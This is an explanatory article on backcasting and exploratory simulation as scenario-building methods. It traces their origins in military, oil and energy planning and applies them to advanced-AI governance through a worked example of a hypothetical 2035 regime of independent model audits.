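# Backcasting and exploratory simulation: constructing scenarios of advanced AI

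## What backcasting and exploratory simulation are

Backcasting and exploratory simulation are two ways of building scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how the future might go. In backcasting, a researcher chooses a future situation and works backward to the present, step by step, to find what would have to happen to bring it about. In exploratory simulation, the researcher starts from the present, sets rules for how things change and follows them forward to see where they lead. Both methods grew out of military, corporate and energy planning between the 1950s and the early 1980s. Researchers now also use them to think about advanced artificial intelligence.

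### Basic terms

A *scenario* is a specific account of a possible future, usually including the path that leads to it. In April 2025, for example, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a narrative with dated events in which AI overtakes human ability. According to Goeminne and Mutombo's *The Field of Scenarios*, the 1960s American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener used the word only for a course of events, and wrote of "images of the future" when they meant the situation at the end of it. Practitioners now use "scenario" for either.

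A forecast states what will happen or how probable it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, down from 2060 a year earlier. A scenario's author doesn't have to claim that it will happen or say how probable it is, and may find even an improbable one worth writing because of what it would demand of the people in it.

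An *end-state* is the future situation, set at a particular date, from which a backcast starts. One example is a world in which, at the end of 2035, an international inspectorate monitors every data centre large enough to train a superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task).

*Backcasting* is reasoning from a stipulated end-state back to the present to find what would have to happen first. From the 2035 end-state, one would reason that inspectors need a right of entry, that this right requires a treaty, and that the treaty requires governments to be able to locate one another's data centres. The reasoning continues until it reaches something a government could begin this year. Statisticians use "backcasting" differently, to mean estimating unknown past values from later data.

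*Exploratory simulation* runs stated dynamics forward from the present, using equations, players or step-by-step narrative, without fixing the result. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, uses equations. Davidson assumed that AI eventually does most of the cognitive work in research and development, and found that even modest automation at the start then speeds up progress substantially. A user of such a model chooses its parameters, which stay fixed during a run but can vary between runs, and the equations determine the end point.

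### Three questions about the future

The most widely used way of sorting scenarios is by what the user wants to know. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) called scenarios predictive if they address what will happen, explorative if they address what can happen, and normative if they address how a specific target can be reached. They divided each group into two types.

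Predictive scenarios include ordinary forecasts, which assume that the most likely development occurs, and what-if scenarios, which assume a particular event in the near future. For example, a what-if scenario might describe what happens to AI training if exports of advanced chips stop next year. Explorative scenarios extend further into the future and are meant to differ widely from one another. Some vary only what the user cannot control, such as how fast American and Chinese models improve if the user is a small country's AI regulator. Others vary the user's own decisions, such as whether the regulator requires a licence for large training runs.

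There are two kinds of normative scenario, depending on whether existing arrangements can deliver the target. If they can, planners adjust and optimise them. If the prevailing structure blocks the necessary changes, the scenario has to include a break with current trends. Planners mainly use backcasting for this second kind, typically over 25 to 50 years, as Goeminne and Mutombo explain. The 2035 inspectorate is an example of the second kind, since no present institution could grow into it by small adjustments.

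Exploratory simulation mainly addresses the second question, though this depends on how people use the output. If someone runs a takeoff model with a range of inputs and reports the spread of results, the work is explorative. If they run the same model, declare one set of inputs the most probable, and report the resulting date, they are making a forecast. Börjeson and colleagues counted such forecasts as scenarios because many practitioners do, but noted that Kahn and Wiener would not have.

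### Direction and value

The word "normative" causes trouble, because it runs together two choices: which way the reasoning goes, and whether the author picked the outcome for its value. After examining about 70 scenario studies, van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003), in *An updated scenario typology*, listed these as separate characteristics. One is the inclusion of norms. The other is the vantage point, which is the present in what they call forecasting scenarios and a specific future situation in backcasting ones. ("Forecasting" here means only that the reasoning runs forward. It implies no claim about probability.)

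Van Notten and colleagues separated the two but still described backcasting as "normative by nature", because it explores paths to desirable futures. John Robinson, who named the method, also called it explicitly normative. In a passage that the consultancy The Cynefin Co reproduces, he defined backcasting by its concern with how people can obtain desirable futures.

This is a fair description of most published backcasts, but it is logically too narrow. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), reviewing five decades of the literature in *Consolidating backcasting*, write that a backcast may start from a "desirable or undesirable" endpoint, and Kok (2011) also counts pessimistic scenarios as backcasts. Kishita and colleagues add that normative scenarios, as Börjeson's group defined them, are about fulfilling a goal and do not require anyone to value it. Anyone who backcasts must choose an end-state,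 but they may choose it because they hope for it, because they fear it, or simply because it marks a convenient threshold.

It is therefore clearer to call a scenario normative when its author chose it because the outcome is wanted or feared, whichever way the author built it. The two choices then give four combinations, here with AI examples:

| | Outcome chosen because it is wanted or feared | Outcome not chosen for its value |
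|---|---|---|
| **Forward from the present** | Run a model of AI development under many policies, keep the runs in which humans stay in control, and look for what those runs have in common. | Run the same model with a range of growth rates and report wherever each run ends. |
| **Backward from an end-state** | Wanted: start from the 2035 inspectorate and ask what had to come first. Unwanted: start from an AI-run attack that disables a national power grid in 2030 and ask what had to go wrong first. | Start from "AI does half of all AI research in 2029", because the threshold is easy to recognise, and ask what would have to precede it. |

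There is a well-known precedent for combining forward reasoning with a normative aim. During South Africa's transition from apartheid, politicians, activists, academics and business people met at Mont Fleur to reason forward from the country's situation in the early 1990s. Three of their four stories ended badly. In the fourth, an inclusive political settlement and cautious economic policy led to long-term growth. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) observes that the participants were looking for a good outcome but did not presuppose one, and they learned as much from the stories that ended badly as from the one that ended well.

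Backcasts from unwanted outcomes are useful in security work. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025) describes a framework in which analysts work backward from plausible future conditions, drawing on simulated attacks and geopolitical signals, to identify the beliefs behind an organisation's sense of safety, which they can then test. The procedure resembles a backcast from a goal, but the reader uses the result to prevent the outcome, because each necessary step towards the power-grid attack is a point where someone could stop it.

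### Where the methods came from

Kahn worked at RAND, a research organisation founded in 1946 under exclusive contract to the US Air Force. Its researchers developed mathematical game theory, but they also ran war games in which people played opposing generals, because formal models handled human decisions badly. Hughes reports that Kahn borrowed the term "scenario" from the film industry and used scenarios to think through nuclear war. In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn described a ladder of acts, from low-level crisis to all-out war, that governments could climb up or down.

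The oil company Shell took up Kahn's approach around 1970. Wack, the economist who directed the work, wrote in *Scenarios* (1985) that Shell's planning system had until then looked six years ahead to a world of "more of the same". His team in France first built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would liberalise its oil market, but these did not help anyone make decisions. The planners then considered what the government of each oil-producing country would want. By 1972 they had concluded that no country had both ample reserves and a motive to pump as much as consumers would demand. They therefore expected a shortage, though they were unsure when it would come, and the oil crisis began in 1973.

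Wack called such findings "predetermined elements", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. After heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people can know that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares in about a week.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a more mechanical kind of forward simulation. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built World3, a computer model in which population, production, consumption, resource use and environmental damage affect one another through feedback. The team did not fix the outcome, but its assumptions strongly influenced it. In 1973, one critic objected that adding technical progress to the sectors that lacked it would postpone the model's catastrophes indefinitely. The MIT team answered that its critics' technological optimism was unfounded.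 Running the model could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what should go into it.

Backcasting came from energy policy, where the standard practice was to extend past growth in demand and then plan supply to match. In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976), a physicist working for Friends of the Earth, noted that most official projections showed American primary energy demand rising from about 75 quadrillion British thermal units a year to between 130 and 170 by 2000. Meeting that demand would take 450 to 800 nuclear reactors and 500 to 800 very large coal-fired power stations. Lovins called this the "hard" path and contrasted it with a "soft" path based on efficient use and on renewable sources matched to the tasks people need energy for. On the soft path, demand would reach about 95 quadrillion units in 2000 and then decline.

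Energy planners had reasons to distrust extrapolation besides the size of these numbers. Lovins complained that official demand forecasts made as late as 1972 had ignored the effects of prices and conservation. The omission mattered even more because building plants to meet a forecast raises prices. Utilities borrow to pay for the plants, electricity becomes more expensive, and customers then use less than the forecast assumed.

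The oil shocks exposed a second weakness of forecasting. Wack argued that forecasts are dangerous because they work reasonably well while the world stays much the same, then fail at the major shifts, when people need them most. In 1978, one respected oil company published a range for future world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it.

Robinson's objection was political. He argued that analysts who present a projection as an objective prediction obscure how much the outcome depends on choices the public can still make. This mattered in energy because Lovins expected commitments to the hard path to rule out the soft one. Robinson wanted analysts to focus on "feasibility and choice" instead of likelihood. The early soft-path studies already did something similar. According to Wilson, Tansey and Leroy in *Integrated Backcasting*, these studies took experts' account of a desirable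 future and examined how feasible it was.

Lovins called the method "backward-looking analysis" in 1977. Its lasting name, backcasting, comes from *Energy backcasting* (Robinson, 1982), which proposed setting policy goals first and then determining how to meet them. By 1990 the method had a full procedure, and *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) recommended it for changes 20 to 100 years ahead.

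### Why AI forecasters need both

No society has yet gone through a transition to AI that far exceeds human ability, so forecasters have no past case to extrapolate from. Sarma and colleagues think historical analogies have limited value for this reason. They add that some inputs to AI development are still useful for prediction, above all computing power, whose growth follows from the economics of hardware.

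The inputs to AI development can at least be measured. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train frontier language models has been growing about fivefold a year, and the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. These trends are perhaps the nearest thing in AI to rain that has already fallen on the upper Ganges, from which a flood downstream can be predicted. Measures of ability follow trends too. The research organisation METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forward simulation can start from figures like these.

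An exploratory simulation cannot simply extend current trends. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, describes forecasts made in early 2026, when the earlier trend implied that the best models would handle tasks of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the researcher already thought the forecasts were much too conservative. If AI takes over more of AI research, the growth rates themselves may change, and a simulation has to represent that feedback explicitly.

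Growth rates also leave out what people might decide to do. Sarma and colleagues note that a decision-maker who is given a forecast that some event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. Backcasting starts from the result the action is meant to achieve, or the disaster it is meant to prevent, and so draws attention to the laws, institutions and agreements involved. But it doesn't account for how fast AI advances in the meantime. Suppose the backcast from the 2035 inspectorate allows four years for negotiating the treaty. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would by then use about 600 times as much computing power as when the talks began, and the inspectors might need powers that none of the negotiators had thought to ask for.

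## Specifying the end-state

Any vagueness in the end-state of a backcast carries over into every step derived from it. "By 2035, the world governs AI responsibly" is an extreme example. Almost any history fits it, since an optimist could say that a few voluntary pledges meet the goal. Working backward from it yields no steps, because nothing in particular has to happen first.

One hypothetical end-state is that, by the end of 2035, independent auditors check every large AI training run in the US, the EU and China before anyone uses the model. (A training run is the computation that turns data into a finished model.) A single large model in use without an audit would show that this end-state had not been reached. But two people who accept this description could still work backward to different laws, because one might picture inspectors who can block a launch and the other a consultant whom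 the developer pays to fill in a form.

### The details to settle

An author can remove most of this ambiguity by settling a few dimensions in advance.

| Dimension | Question | The audit end-state |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When must the situation hold? | On 31 December 2035, for every large run completed that year. |
| Actors | Who has to do what? | All developers in the three places submit their runs, including government and military laboratories. |
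| AI capability | What can AI do by then? | AI does most AI research under human direction. No superintelligence exists. |
| Power | Who can compel, and who can refuse? | Each government can still stop its largest developers from using a model. No developer is more than a year ahead of its rivals. |
| Institutions | Which bodies and rules exist? | The law requires audits. Governments license the auditors, and developers neither choose nor pay them. Auditors can test the model and read the training records. |
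| Left open | What may vary? | Whether the legal basis is one treaty or three separate laws, whether auditors are public bodies or private firms, and how well the US and China get along. |

Some ordinary words need definitions too. "Use" has to include the developer's own use, or a company could let a new model run its research for months before any auditor saw it. "Large" is harder to define because the largest runs keep growing. The audit end-state counts a run as large if it uses at least a tenth as much computing power as the largest run to date. If a law passed in 2028 instead fixed the threshold at the size of that year's largest run, and computing power kept growing at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI has measured, the largest run of 2035 would be about 78,000 times bigger than the threshold, and the law would cover a great many models that nobody worries about. The relative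 threshold could still miss dangerous models, since better training methods may produce them from runs below it.

The last row of the table matters as much as the others. *Methods of future and scenario analysis* (Kosow and Gaßner, 2008) explains that a scenario is meant to highlight the central elements of a possible future rather than describe it fully. A detail belongs in the end-state if changing it could turn success into failure. If developers chose their own auditors, the audits would no longer be independent, so the author has to specify who chooses them. The choice between a treaty and three separate laws affects the route but not the result, so the author can leave it to the backcast.

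### A full picture or a list of principles

Some planners think even this much detail is a mistake. Holmberg and Robert (2000), in *Backcasting*, recommended that sustainability planners work back from a set of principles that do not overlap and are general enough to coordinate different sectors of society. The planner states only the conditions that any acceptable future society must meet, and does not describe the society itself.

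The best-known set of such principles was derived by tracing a great many kinds of social and ecological damage to a few basic errors in how societies design and run things, according to the Alliance for Strategic Sustainable Development's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development*. Each principle puts a "not" in front of one of those errors. The principles rule out some designs without choosing among those that remain. The Natural Step, an organisation that promotes the method, compares it to chess, where players do not know what the final position will look like but know what counts as checkmate.

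A version for the audit example might have three principles: no developer uses a large model until someone else has examined its dangers, no examiner depends on the developer for money or information, and no government exempts its own models.

These principles would also permit worlds without an audit industry. For instance, the three governments might do all large training in a shared laboratory where each country's scientists examine the others' work. In *Walking together by asking questions*, Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026) warn against confusing ends with means. In their energy example, eliminating fossil carbon emissions is an end, while switching from oil to biofuels is one means to it. By that standard, auditing is one means of keeping dangerous models out of use, and an author who makes it the end-state excludes all the others.

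Detailed end-states also tend to include present-day assumptions. Saglietti and colleagues note the risk of projecting today's ideals into the future, and The Natural Step argues that overly specific scenarios may limit innovation. For example, an author writing in 2026 may imagine human inspectors reading training records, even though AI systems might do most of the inspecting by 2035.

However, principles give a planner little to work back from. "No examiner depends on the developer for money" does not specify who pays the examiners, how many there are or who trains them, all of which someone has to arrange years ahead. A list of exclusions also depends on understanding the possible harms. AI researchers have no settled account of how advanced AI would go wrong, so their list could easily omit the most important error. For a specific policy less than ten years away, the full description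 is probably the better starting point. Planners can then use the principles to check whether a proposed route still serves the original purpose.

### Building worlds for 2045

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, ran a contest that combined the two approaches. It set a short list of conditions for 2045 and offered at least $100,000 in prizes for detailed descriptions of worlds that met them.

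Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the organisers defined as AI at least as good as a human at every task, had to have existed for five years or more. Technology was advancing rapidly and AI was transforming the world sector by sector. The US, the EU and China had kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America were rising quickly. There had been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looked bright.

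Entrants had to explain how the world got there with a timeline from 2022 to 2045 that gave at least two events and one statistic for each year. The organisers disqualified anyone who covered fewer than ten years. Entrants also wrote two short stories about a day in someone's life in 2045, made a piece of art, music or video, and answered 14 questions, most of them in under 250 words. Several questions covered the dimensions of a full end-state: how people had kept AGI safe, whether one system was far more powerful than the rest, who held national decision-making power, and which new institution had mattered. Others required details that writers of optimistic futures can easily leave out, such as the life expectancy of the richest 1 percent and the poorest 20 percent, or which human rights Americans enjoyed less fully than in 2022.

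The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page records 144 teams from 44 countries. The judges looked for worlds that were plausible, aspirational, internally coherent and consistent with the ground rules, but not necessarily the most probable. Under the contest plan, the judges would pick 20 finalists, open them to public comment for a month and use the comments in ranking them.

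The organisers wanted this much detail for practical reasons. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre gives the example of a writer whose character gets into a self-driving car, and who then has to decide who owns the car and whether it spies on a passenger who has been drinking. A similar exercise in 2019, with about 40 or 50 participants, produced the idea of AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their user's interest, and two published papers came out of it.

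Some readers of the announcement thought the ground rules contradicted one another. One commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and a complete transformation of the world soon after, and so thought no story with five years of AGI and a familiar balance of power could be plausible. An organiser replied that rapid takeoff was not guaranteed, and that forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about a 20 percent chance that takeoff would last more than 60 months. The organisers had deliberately changed one big thing and kept much of the rest of the world as it was. Aguirre admits in the podcast that there is some tension between AGI and a world this recognisable, and says that resolving it was part of the entrants' job.

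Another commenter pointed out that the contradiction depends on what "AGI" means. If the term includes AI that exists several years before the great transformation, the rules are reasonably compatible. But the stricter the definition, the harder they are to reconcile, and "at least as good as a human at every task" is strict. The capability row of an end-state therefore needs a definition before anyone can tell whether the other rows are compatible with it.

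Another objection applies to any end-state chosen because it is desirable. A commenter worried that entrants would reach a good 2045 by setting variables that nobody controls, such as the speed of takeoff or the difficulty of making AI safe, to "easy mode". The commenter compared this to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID-19. Many would have imagined a less infectious virus and better masks, and a government that planned on that basis might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too weak to stop the disease. The commenter advised giving these variables realistic values and then proposing actions, however difficult, that lead from there to a good result.

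The audit end-state would break this rule if it included the claim that auditors catch every dangerous model, because governments can require and fund audits but can't make the tests work by decision.

### Striking out impossible combinations

A contradiction is easy to miss when the conflicting statements are pages apart. Suppose the audit scenario includes one passage in which independent auditors check every large training run, and another in which each government keeps its military AI work secret from everyone outside its armed forces. Each is easy to imagine, but they cannot both be true if a military trains large models.

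Analysts can look for such conflicts systematically with morphological analysis. They list the factors that matter and the options for each, form every combination, and strike out those that contain incompatible options. They can check pairs of options instead of whole combinations, because ruling out a pair removes every combination that contains it. If every factor is a yes-or-no question, each incompatible pair rules out a quarter of all combinations.

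The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used this method in 2024 and 2025 to build AI scenarios for policymakers. It started with 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible. For example, it dropped a public backlash against AI because this would act mainly through other factors, such as the chance of an international agreement, and job losses because they would largely follow from how autonomous AI had become.

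Each remaining factor became a yes-or-no question with a stated threshold. For automated AI research, the answer was yes if AI agents could speed up the whole research process at least threefold. For an international safety agreement, it was yes if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, accepted binding limits on AI development.

Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team describes four exclusions, which rest on quite different grounds:

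- An escalating US–China race without automated AI research. The team thought governments would not make AI a national security priority unless AI was accelerating its own development.
- One developer at least a year ahead of all others, together with a US lead over China of less than a year and no international agreement. The team treated this as a contradiction.
- Powerful models that anyone can download, together with safeguards good enough to prevent large-scale misuse. The team considered this possible but less relevant to policy, and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.
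- Neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to make very capable AI share its developer's goals. The team reasoned that the lack of such a method matters less if AI remains less capable.

Only the second exclusion is presented as a matter of logic, and it assumes without saying so that the front-runner is American. If the front-runner were Chinese, it could be a year ahead of everyone and the American lead over China would still be "less than a year", since there would be no American lead. The third exclusion is an editorial choice, so a policymaker deciding whether to restrict downloadable models should not take the omission of that combination as evidence that it is unlikely.

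Together, the four exclusions would leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team reached about ten storylines by grouping similar combinations and judging which differences mattered to decision-makers, so most of the final selection came from judgement rather than the consistency check.

The storylines changed again after 20 outside experts commented on them. For instance, the team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long stand-off more likely, so the team kept both endings. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting five scenarios, Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, which differ mainly in how fast AI advances and how many organisations control it. The Centre gave none of them a probability. In Plateau, progress slows until a leading company gambles on one huge training run in 2027. In one ending,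 the run disappoints, investment collapses and people make good use of modest AI. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and a research collective breaks its safeguards, which leads to a wave of automated hacking.

### Checking whether a combination would hold together

Two options can be compatible and still hinder each other. Cross-impact balance, a method Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, can detect this. Experts rate how strongly each option for one factor promotes or hinders each option for every other factor, from −3 to +3. A combination is consistent if each option in it gets at least as much total support from the other chosen options as any alternative for the same factor would.

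Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, express the rule as a formula. In simpler notation, write $c(a, b)$ for the score that option *a* gives to option *b*. Within a combination *z*, an option *b* of factor *F* then has the support

$$S_z(b) = \sum_{G \neq F} c(z_G, b)$$

where *G* stands for each of the other factors in turn and $z_G$ is the option that *z* contains for it. The combination is consistent if, in every factor *F*, the chosen option $z_F$ has at least as much support as each alternative *b*:

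$$S_z(z_F) \geq S_z(b)$$

In the audit end-state, the law requires audits and auditors have full access to the model and its records. The end-state does not specify relations between the US and China. The invented scores below help show whether it can leave them open. Each row gives the influence of one option on the options in the columns.

| | Audits required | Audits voluntary | Limited cooperation | Open race | Full access | Restricted access |
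|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Audits required** | – | – | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| **Audits voluntary** | – | – | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| **Limited cooperation** | +2 | −2 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| **Open race** | −3 | +3 | – | – | −2 | +2 |
| **Full access** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| **Restricted access** | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | – | – |

One possible combination is required audits, limited cooperation and full access. Required audits score +3 (+2 from cooperation and +1 from full access), while voluntary audits would score −3. Limited cooperation scores +2 (+1 from each of the other two options), while an open race would score −2. Full access scores +3 (+2 and +1 from the other two options), while restricted access would score −3. Each chosen option scores higher than its alternative, so the combination passes.

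If an open race replaces cooperation, the combination fails. Required audits get −3 from the race and +1 from full access, a total of −2, while voluntary audits would get +2. The race also scores lower than cooperation, −2 to +2, because these scores assume that thorough audits reassure both sides. Full access ties with restricted access at 0, which counts as a pass, but one failure is enough to rule out the combination. If the scores are right, the author cannot leave US–China relations open and has to add cooperation to the end-state.

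Only one other of the eight possible combinations passes the consistency check: voluntary audits, an open race and restricted access. Passing therefore doesn't show that anyone would want the result.

The outcome also depends heavily on individual scores. Someone might argue that rivals have more reason to insist on inspections because they distrust each other, and so reverse the −3 and +3 in the row for an open race. Required audits with full access would still fail during a race, but the world of voluntary audits would no longer pass. Instead, a world would pass where the law requires audits, the race continues and auditors see only what developers choose to show them. That world would satisfy a loosely worded audit end-state, which is a good reason to specify the auditors' access in the end-state.

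### Asking an AI model to fill in the matrix

Real studies need far more scores than this. With 15 factors and three options each, experts have to make 1,890 separate judgements, and the options can be combined in more than 14 million ways. For a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050, Ross and Ross had a single AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, make the judgements by playing five experts, on policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. They instructed the simulated experts to argue, record their disagreements and not converge too quickly, and then to agree on every score and on a confidence level from 1 to 5.

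In the next stage, software runs the analysis many times, each time drawing new scores around the agreed values, with a wider spread where confidence was low. It also adds random shocks. The share of runs in which a combination stays consistent measures how robust it is. In the three-factor example, this would quickly show how much depends on the influence of an open race on the law.

The simulated panel costs much less than a series of workshops, and its transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words, let readers look up the reasoning behind any score. Human panels seldom leave such a record. But one model wrote all five parts, so the "experts" may share the same blind spots, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different careers. The model also supplied the confidence levels, so an error it rated with high confidence will look robust. Ross and Ross suggest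 that several different models could play the experts, which would help to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

They also warn that a combination can be consistent in this sense without making a coherent story. In the audit example, required audits, cooperation and full access would support one another once all three were in place. But under the original scores, the open race, voluntary audits and restricted access support one another just as well, and the matrix doesn't show how the US and China would get out of that situation.

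## Working backwards from the end-state to the present

After settling on a consistent end-state, the scenario's author has to construct a history that leads to it, by repeatedly asking what must already be true just before the point reached so far. This question is central to the method, but published backcasting procedures include surprisingly little guidance on how to answer it. Most of their steps deal with preparing for the question or using the results.

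### The published procedures

Robinson's 1990 procedure has six steps. The analyst decides what the study is for, sets goals and constraints, describes the present system, lists the outside influences the study takes as given, constructs the scenario, and assesses its social, economic and environmental effects. In the audit example, one outside influence would be the growth of computing power. If the scenario is physically inconsistent or would do serious harm, the analyst rebuilds it. Robinson did not specify who should choose the goals.

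In *Essence of Backcasting* (1996), the Swedish researcher Dreborg concentrated on when the method is worth using rather than proposing a new sequence of steps. It suits complex, persistent problems that call for major change, especially when dominant trends are part of the problem, some of the harm falls on outsiders, and there is enough time for a radical alternative to develop. AI auditing meets most of these conditions. Competition pushes developers to release models quickly, and people who never agreed to the risk would bear much of the harm from a dangerous one. Nine years is rather short by Dreborg's standards, though. Dreborg also thought that people's sense of what is reasonable can block change, and wanted the results of backcasting to reach political parties, companies and the public as well as governments.

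Quist and Vergragt drew on Dutch projects that involved many outside participants. Their 2006 paper, *Past and future of backcasting*, arranged the work in five steps:

1. Analyse the problem and agree on goals and assumptions.
2. Develop a vision of the future.
3. Work backwards from the vision.
4. Elaborate the result and draw up an agenda for action.
5. Embed the results in organisations and encourage people to act on them.

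Participants may go back to an earlier step at any point. Companies, researchers, governments and public interest groups take part because they know things the analysts don't and because some of them will have to carry out the agenda.

Quist and Vergragt's approach differs from Robinson's mainly in who does the work and where it ends. Robinson's analyst finishes with an assessment of effects, whereas Quist and Vergragt continue until someone has taken up the results. They also make backward reasoning a separate step, while Robinson used "backcasting" for the whole approach. In practice the step is hard to confine to one stage. The organisers of a European project on sustainable households, which ran from 1998 to 2000, planned to do all the backward reasoning in a single workshop but ended up doing it through much of the project, including while writing and assessing the scenarios.

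By 2022 the literature had grown to 753 papers, and Kishita and colleagues found them so varied that the label "backcasting study" is not very informative. They offer 14 choices rather than another fixed sequence, grouped under four questions: when to use backcasting, which type to use, how to apply it, and what it should produce. The most useful choice here is between goal-oriented studies, which mainly describe a future that meets the goal, and path-oriented studies, which mainly focus on how to get there. One path-oriented study used simulation, without public participation, to find technically feasible ways for Japan to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 80 percent by 2050. In a goal-oriented study for a Japanese city, citizens attended workshops to help develop visions and pathways for a 75 percent cut.

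Kishita and colleagues have not yet used their framework to design a new project, and they acknowledge that it needs more validation. Their examples suggest that the last of Quist and Vergragt's steps is difficult. A Dutch project on sustainable lifestyles had no clear impact in the Netherlands, and an earlier one on food consumption led to proposals but little implementation.

The backward step remains loosely defined. A guide from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) describes a workshop in which participants brainstorm the changes needed to reach the desired future, test and refine them, choose a pathway and put its key events on a timeline. This is a sensible workshop procedure, but it doesn't specify what makes a change needed rather than optional. *Carving the transformation pathways to sustainable futures* (Duygan, Binder and Meylan, 2025) observes that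 most backcasts lack formal tools, which makes the reasoning behind their conclusions hard to trace. Some elementary logic helps make the backward step more precise.

### Necessary conditions, helpful ones and alternatives

A condition is necessary if the end-state cannot come about without it. To test a condition, the author imagines that the end-state has arrived without it and tries to explain how. If the end-state is that independent auditors check every large training run in 2035, a trained workforce is necessary, because nobody can explain how the checks would happen without auditors. A disaster caused by an unaudited model might well hurry an auditing law through, but legislatures could pass the law without one, so the disaster is only helpful.

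An author who treats the disaster as necessary will conclude that reformers can do little until it happens, while one who treats a necessary condition as a convenience may leave it until too late. For example, the end-state gives auditors the right to read training records, which is useless unless developers have kept them. If a large run takes six months and finishes in January 2035, its developer has to be keeping suitable records by the middle of 2034. This requirement is easy to miss when looking forward from the present, but an author working backwards will find it almost at once.

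Necessary conditions form chains. If the end-state *E* requires *C*, and *C* requires *D*, then without *D* there can be no *E*:

$$E \Rightarrow C \Rightarrow D, \quad \text{so} \quad \neg D \Rightarrow \neg E$$

Meeting every necessary condition for an end-state does not guarantee that it will happen. Governments could have the test methods, standards and trained workforce that audits require, and one legislature could still vote against the audits. A backcast made only of necessary conditions therefore shows what would prevent the end-state, but doesn't show that anything would bring it about.

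Often an end-state requires at least one of several conditions, but no particular one. For example, either one treaty or three separate laws could provide the legal basis. The author should write these as an either/or branch, because the failure of treaty talks would not rule out the end-state if the separate laws were still possible. Some backcasters draw these branches as logic trees, and others have borrowed fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Any condition that appears on every branch is necessary for the end-state. Reliable methods for testing models are one such condition, because auditors need them whatever the legal basis.

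This conclusion depends on the list of branches being complete. Suppose the author assumes that auditors must be newly recruited, and so lists a recruitment drive as a necessary condition. If governments could instead transfer staff who already test models, the drive is only one of two options. It helps to ask someone who dislikes the plan to find a way around a condition before calling it necessary.

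Backward reasoning can also be less efficient than forward reasoning when an end-state has too many possible predecessors. *Why people predict backward or forward*, an account of a psychological study, compares computer models that predict in each direction. Backward reasoning needs fewer predictions when possible future events outnumber possible past ones, and forward reasoning needs fewer when the reverse is true. The present state of AI could lead to many futures, which favours starting from one specified end-state. But an end-state as vague as "AI causes a financial crisis" could have dozens of different predecessors, and working back through them all might take longer than following a few developments forward.

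### A timetable for the audits

The author turns the conditions into a timetable by adding durations, and also records how each condition could come about and who would have to act. In the audit example, researchers would need to develop methods for testing models. Standards bodies would turn these into rules about what an auditor must check and what counts as a failure. Legislatures would make the audits compulsory, and governments would ensure that auditors were hired and accredited. The audits would then have to continue throughout 2035, because the end-state covers every large run completed that year.

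The durations below are illustrative. In the first schedule, each step waits for the one before it. In the second, legislators write the law while others work on the methods and standards.

| Step | Duration | Latest start, one step at a time | Latest start, law in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop test methods | 3 years | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
| Write standards | 1 year | End of 2029 | End of 2031 |
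| Pass the law | 2 years | End of 2030 | End of 2030 |
| Hire and accredit auditors | 2 years | End of 2032 | End of 2032 |
| Run audits for a full year | 1 year | End of 2034 | End of 2034 |

Doing the steps one at a time takes nine years, so the work has to start by the end of 2026. Working on the law in parallel with the other steps cuts the total to seven years, so starting then would leave two years to spare.

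The two years come from a closer look at what must be in place before the law can pass. Legislators who want to write the standards into the law have to wait for them. If the law instead requires auditors to apply whatever standards a named body publishes, it can pass first, and the standards only need to be ready before anyone accredits the auditors. Finished standards would still help legislators know more precisely what the auditors will check.

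The general rule is short. Let *d(x)* be the duration of step *x*, and *T(x)* the least time from now in which it can be finished. If *x* needs all of its prerequisites *p*, it has to wait for the slowest:

$$T(x) = d(x) + \max_p T(p)$$

If any one of the prerequisites is enough, *x* can follow the quickest, and the minimum replaces the maximum. A step with no prerequisites takes only its own duration. In the parallel schedule, hiring waits for both the standards and the law, so the total is

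$$1 + 2 + \max(3 + 1,\; 2) = 7 \text{ years}$$

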